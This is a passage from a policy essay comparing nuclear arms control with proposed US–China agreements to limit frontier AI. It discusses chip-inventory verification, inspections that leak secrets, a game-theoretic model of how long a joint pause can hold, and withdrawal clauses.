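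Lifland would instead use the lead to seek an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to reach an agreement. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This pause would be a much larger concession than Anthropic's six weeks, and so a more convincing one. By Amodei's estimate of the lead, the two governments would have 6 to 12 months to reach an agreement before China caught up, whereas START I took nine years to negotiate.

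## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Governments that wanted to limit AI within a year or two would have little time to invent new methods, so they would probably borrow existing ones from nuclear treaties. Some of those methods would not suit AI. Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even in those cases, because we can learn from why a method would fail for AI.

The nuclear weapons specialist Panda (2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification in *Trust, but P(verify)*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, by trying to detect in time whether anyone has diverted enough material for a bomb. Under arms control treaties such as START I, rival governments check each other's weapons. Panda thinks that people who apply nuclear ideas to AI often confuse the two. An AI agreement would probably need both, since each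 government would have to check its own companies and then convince its rival that it had done so.

### Counting chips instead of missiles

A trained AI model is harder to count than a missile because it is a file that anyone with access can copy, while a missile is large, takes years to develop and sits in a silo that satellites can photograph. Most proposals for monitoring AI therefore involve counting the equipment that developers need to train a model. Frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, and data centres that use a great deal of power.

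In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how such an agreement between the United States and China might work. Each country could still do training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute, as long as it declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Each would then have warning of what the other was building. The agreement would restrict them less than a cap on capability, but it would be easier to accept.

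Each country first lists its advanced chips and their locations, and the other checks the list against export records, satellite pictures and its own intelligence. Suppose the threshold is 10 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips working for 100 days, and a country has a million chips. A secret run of that size would take 500 days if the country hid 2 per cent of its chips, and 100 days if it hid 10 per cent. The list can therefore contain some errors, but larger errors leave less time to discover a secret run.

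Operators of the declared data centres would then keep records of how they used their chips, in a form that shows whether anyone has altered them. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with the inventory. If 50,000 chips were missing from the records for three months, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The governments would have agreed beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

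So far, the system resembles START I, which also combined declarations, regular reports and inspections. But an inspector who found too many warheads on a missile had proof of a violation, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned SS-20 from a legal SS-25 without opening the container. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), written by two researchers at an American national laboratory, notes that nobody has a comparable measurement for whether an AI system is dangerous.

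Training compute is only a rough guide to that danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the secret run that took 500 days would take 250 a year later and 125 the year after. A developer could also divide a run among several firms or countries, or improve a finished model by letting it use more compute for each answer. Daley therefore treats training compute as a near-term warning sign that governments would have to keep revising.

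The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects arms control as a model for AI. It argues that treating AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good argument against a permanent cap, which would restrict medicine and commerce along with weapons. It is weaker against verification, since inspectors can count chips and factories.

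Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. In Hatz's summary, Baker argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods and institutions early. But Hatz also reports two differences from uranium: chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and once somebody has released a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training.

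### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman showed that inspections can fail by revealing too much as well as too little. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists conditions that affect the severity of this problem, including whether different capabilities share a site and how open a country's security establishment already is. Sharing is a particular problem in data centres, where the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check one training run, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis.

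Daley's main argument is that attempts to solve one part of this problem can worsen another. Suppose a country hands over hourly records of chip use, which give its rival a 60 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden run. The rival then develops software that raises the chance to 80 per cent but can also reveal the schedule of a laboratory's experiments. The country therefore switches to handing over only monthly totals, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The rival, now more doubtful than before, asks for inspectors, which makes the country more worried about spying. Stored records make this worse, since a rival can analyse them again years later with better AI.

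Domestic opponents can add to the pressure. During the test-ban debates, some American experts pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Daley expects the same dispute over the size of undeclared training run that a verification system must be able to detect.

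Letting the monitor check compliance without seeing the underlying data could reduce the problem. An article in Lawfare explains how cryptography could help. A country runs an agreed program on its private records and shows its rival the result, with proof that it ran the right program on the right data. The program might report only that no undeclared run exceeded the threshold. This would not prove that the records covered every chip, so the monitor would still need the inventory.

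Daley calls the general requirement "filterability" and wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitor collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a determined government. The feedback loop is also a prediction based on older cases, and the INF negotiators escaped something like it once both leaders wanted the treaty. This suggests that better filters will help most when governments already want to agree.

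### Accepting doubt and preparing early

In the 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than findings from seismology. Panda says that technical limits have constrained nuclear verification but that the main obstacles have been political, and expects the same for AI.

Panda also warns against designing verification around the worst case. The more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to disregard the worst outcomes. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and many people now fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. A government that insists on ruling out every such risk will find no agreement good enough. But one undetected violation could matter more with AI than with missiles. A few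 hidden SS-20s would not have changed the nuclear balance, while a single secret training run might produce a model far ahead of the rest.

Panda recommends starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. Its members spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test ban's monitoring system. An essay from Uppsala University (2025) makes the same case for nuclear disarmament, comparing verification technology to emergency services that a country sets up before a disaster.

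AI researchers do not have two decades to prepare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks it may take a few years of intense effort to develop a verification system that could work on a large scale, even for very sensitive computing. *The Scramble*, an essay on preparing for a sudden deal, argues that negotiators would have to use whatever existed at the time, mainly spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. It therefore favours simpler tools that would be ready and trusted when talks began. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

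Early work also has a political use. In Daley's plan, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each system could detect and what information it would leak, then publish the range of uncertainty. Opponents could still object, but they would have to dispute the test results instead of choosing their own assumptions. This works only if both governments trust the people who run the tests.

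### Why an AI agreement has a clock

When American officials assessed verification for START I, they asked whether they could detect cheating, how much it would matter and whether they could respond in time. Unlike a hidden missile, which does not become more powerful over time, a hidden stock of chips can do more each year because the stock grows and AI methods improve. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* works out what this would mean for a joint pause in AI development.

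In the model, a leader and a follower stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps growing because they also use it to serve customers. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that waited a year would need only 8.6 months, even though the visible gap had not changed. Monitoring that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

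Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both race. If one cheats by racing while the other keeps pausing, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. If the chance of timely discovery is *c*, cheating earns 3.2 − 2.2*c* points on average, which is no better than pausing when *c* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

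The monitors must reach that 32 per cent before the cheat catches up, so they have to work harder when they have less time. Under Gan's assumptions, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by about 10.3 points divided by the number of months available. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5 points, because that is all it gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Can the pause hold? |
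|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The burden reaches 1.5 points 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worthwhile.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
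|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | The pause cannot start |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months instead of six** | 10.9 |
| **Both do the same verified safety research** | 25.5 |

The last change helps because it makes the pause safer and so more worth keeping. Limiting the growth of compute would also allow more time, but it would leave customers with less compute.

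These figures support Panda's case for tolerating doubt, because a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes. But a government that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 per cent of the time. If its rival insisted on a 90 per cent chance of discovery, the monitoring would use up about 5.2 points at the start, more than three times what either side gains from the pause.

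Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The costs leave out the secrets that monitoring might reveal, and including them would shorten the pause. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In one scenario, a follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only that final result mattered, the follower would have gained nothing by cheating.

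Greater danger can weaken the agreement. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the risk, racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing too, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4. A nuclear power that discovered its rival had extra missiles could respond in safer ways, such as hiding more of its own at sea.

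### Ending a limit, or leaving it

Nuclear limits were meant to last or to lead to lower ones. Most supporters of an AI limit want to relax it once AI is safe enough, so they have to say when that would be. Nuclear treaties offer little help with this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specified exactly when its purpose would be met. The agreements mainly set out how a country could leave early.

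Finke assumes that NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute used in a training run, and compares possible conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies may spend the last months preparing to race. A condition based on safety research would be more accurate, but experts do not agree on what progress would be enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to measure, but it would not show that stronger models were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

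Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the safety conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A model for this was the ozone treaties, in which countries first agreed to study the problem and later adopted binding cuts. Finke would instead impose the limits first, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

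A country could leave earlier if extraordinary events threatened its interests, after giving four months' notice. START I required six months' notice and New START three. Finke chose four because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members could leave before the data centre was ready. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to leave. Omitting that right would make the agreement look more permanent, but a government that expects to change its mind might then refuse to join, or might cheat instead of leaving openly.

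In this scenario, the members could not switch off one another's data centres, so a country that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation. The four months' notice gives the others time to restart their own programmes, but only if the departing country keeps to the limit throughout. Withdrawal clauses also leave some cases unsettled. Many countries still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. An AI agreement would need a rule for a member that stays in but stops sending its records.

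Five years is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Unlike the agreement in that example, Finke's cap would let developers keep improving their models with better data and methods. That reduces the reward for cheating, but it also means the cap would not stop developers from reaching dangerous capabilities.

### Equality, companies and a lasting prize

By the 1980s a few hundred missiles more or less would not have stopped either superpower from retaliating, so both could accept limits without fearing for their survival. The first attempt at control, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, came when only the United States had the bomb. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible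 only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This supports Salib's view that China would reject an AI deal that kept it in second place.

The leader has the opposite worry, that a slowdown would help its rival catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else while trying to speed up itself. Daley accepts that a leader that expects its advantage to last has little reason to share warnings. Monitoring makes sense for both sides only if neither is confident that a small lead would become permanent.

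Equal compute can make a pause harder to start. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the pause cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Equal prospects, however, help a pause last. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the strategic control after a race instead of half, the pause would hold for less than three months, because pausing would preserve the leader's advantage and give the follower less reason to comply. An agreement is therefore easier to keep when the two sides expect similar results from a race but neither can break out quickly. The superpowers were in roughly that position, since extra missiles took years to build and would not have won a war.

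Some writers want to create mutual vulnerability for AI as well. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal that Hatz describes, each country would threaten to attack the other's AI infrastructure if the other tried to achieve dominance. This might deter a race for a lasting prize. But it would also give each side a reason to hide and defend its data centres, which would make them harder to count. A mistaken attack could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

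Another difference is that governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy, while private companies develop most frontier AI. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The companies also have trade secrets to protect and rent computing power in other countries, whose governments would have to cooperate. Inspection is still possible under private ownership. Inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the leading American AI companies have asked for outside evaluators. A government would need a law requiring its companies to keep records and admit inspectors.

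In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, the computer scientist Dasdan (2026) compares AI with earlier weapons on eight dimensions. The entries for nuclear weapons and AI are as follows.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic value** | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| **Motives for development** | Mainly military | Military and economic |
| **Separating civilian from military uses** | Partly possible | Not possible |
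| **Verification** | Materials are observable | Difficult, though large-scale compute is partly observable |
| **Effect on reputation** | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| **Substitutes** | Some | None |
| **Barriers to entry** | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and using models |
| **Time available for a treaty** | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI is harder to control on most of these dimensions and considers the mixture of military and economic uses the most important barrier. The entries are Dasdan's own judgements, and the last one is openly a guess. The first three rows overlap because they all reflect AI's commercial value, so counting rows makes the case look stronger than it is. The commercial value is still a real difference, since giving up AI could also mean giving up civilian benefits such as running hospitals more cheaply, while giving up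 SS-20 missiles did not.

The table below compares the conditions that helped the superpowers reach agreement between 1987 and 1991 with those for AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Present in 1987 to 1991? | Present for AI now? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objects that both sides can count** | Yes: missiles, launchers and bombers | Partly: advanced chips and large data centres | Chip inventories and tamper-evident records |
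| **Inspections that protect secrets** | Yes, after long bargaining | No tested system between governments | Joint experiments and cryptographic checks |
| **Time to answer cheating** | Yes: both could still retaliate | Uncertain, and shorter as compute grows | Faster detection, cheaper monitoring and slower growth in compute |
| **No lasting prize for the leader** | Largely: neither could expect to win a nuclear war | Disputed | Evidence that rivals can catch up or that winning is too dangerous, or a way to share the benefits |
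| **Government control of what is limited** | Yes | Only partly: companies own most of it | National laws on records and inspections |
| **Leaders who want limits** | Yes, though for different reasons | Not on the pace of development in Washington; unclear in Beijing | A serious accident, clearer evidence of danger or a change of leaders |
| **Agreed rules for ending or leaving** | Yes for leaving | No | A fixed term, a notice period and agreed safety conditions |
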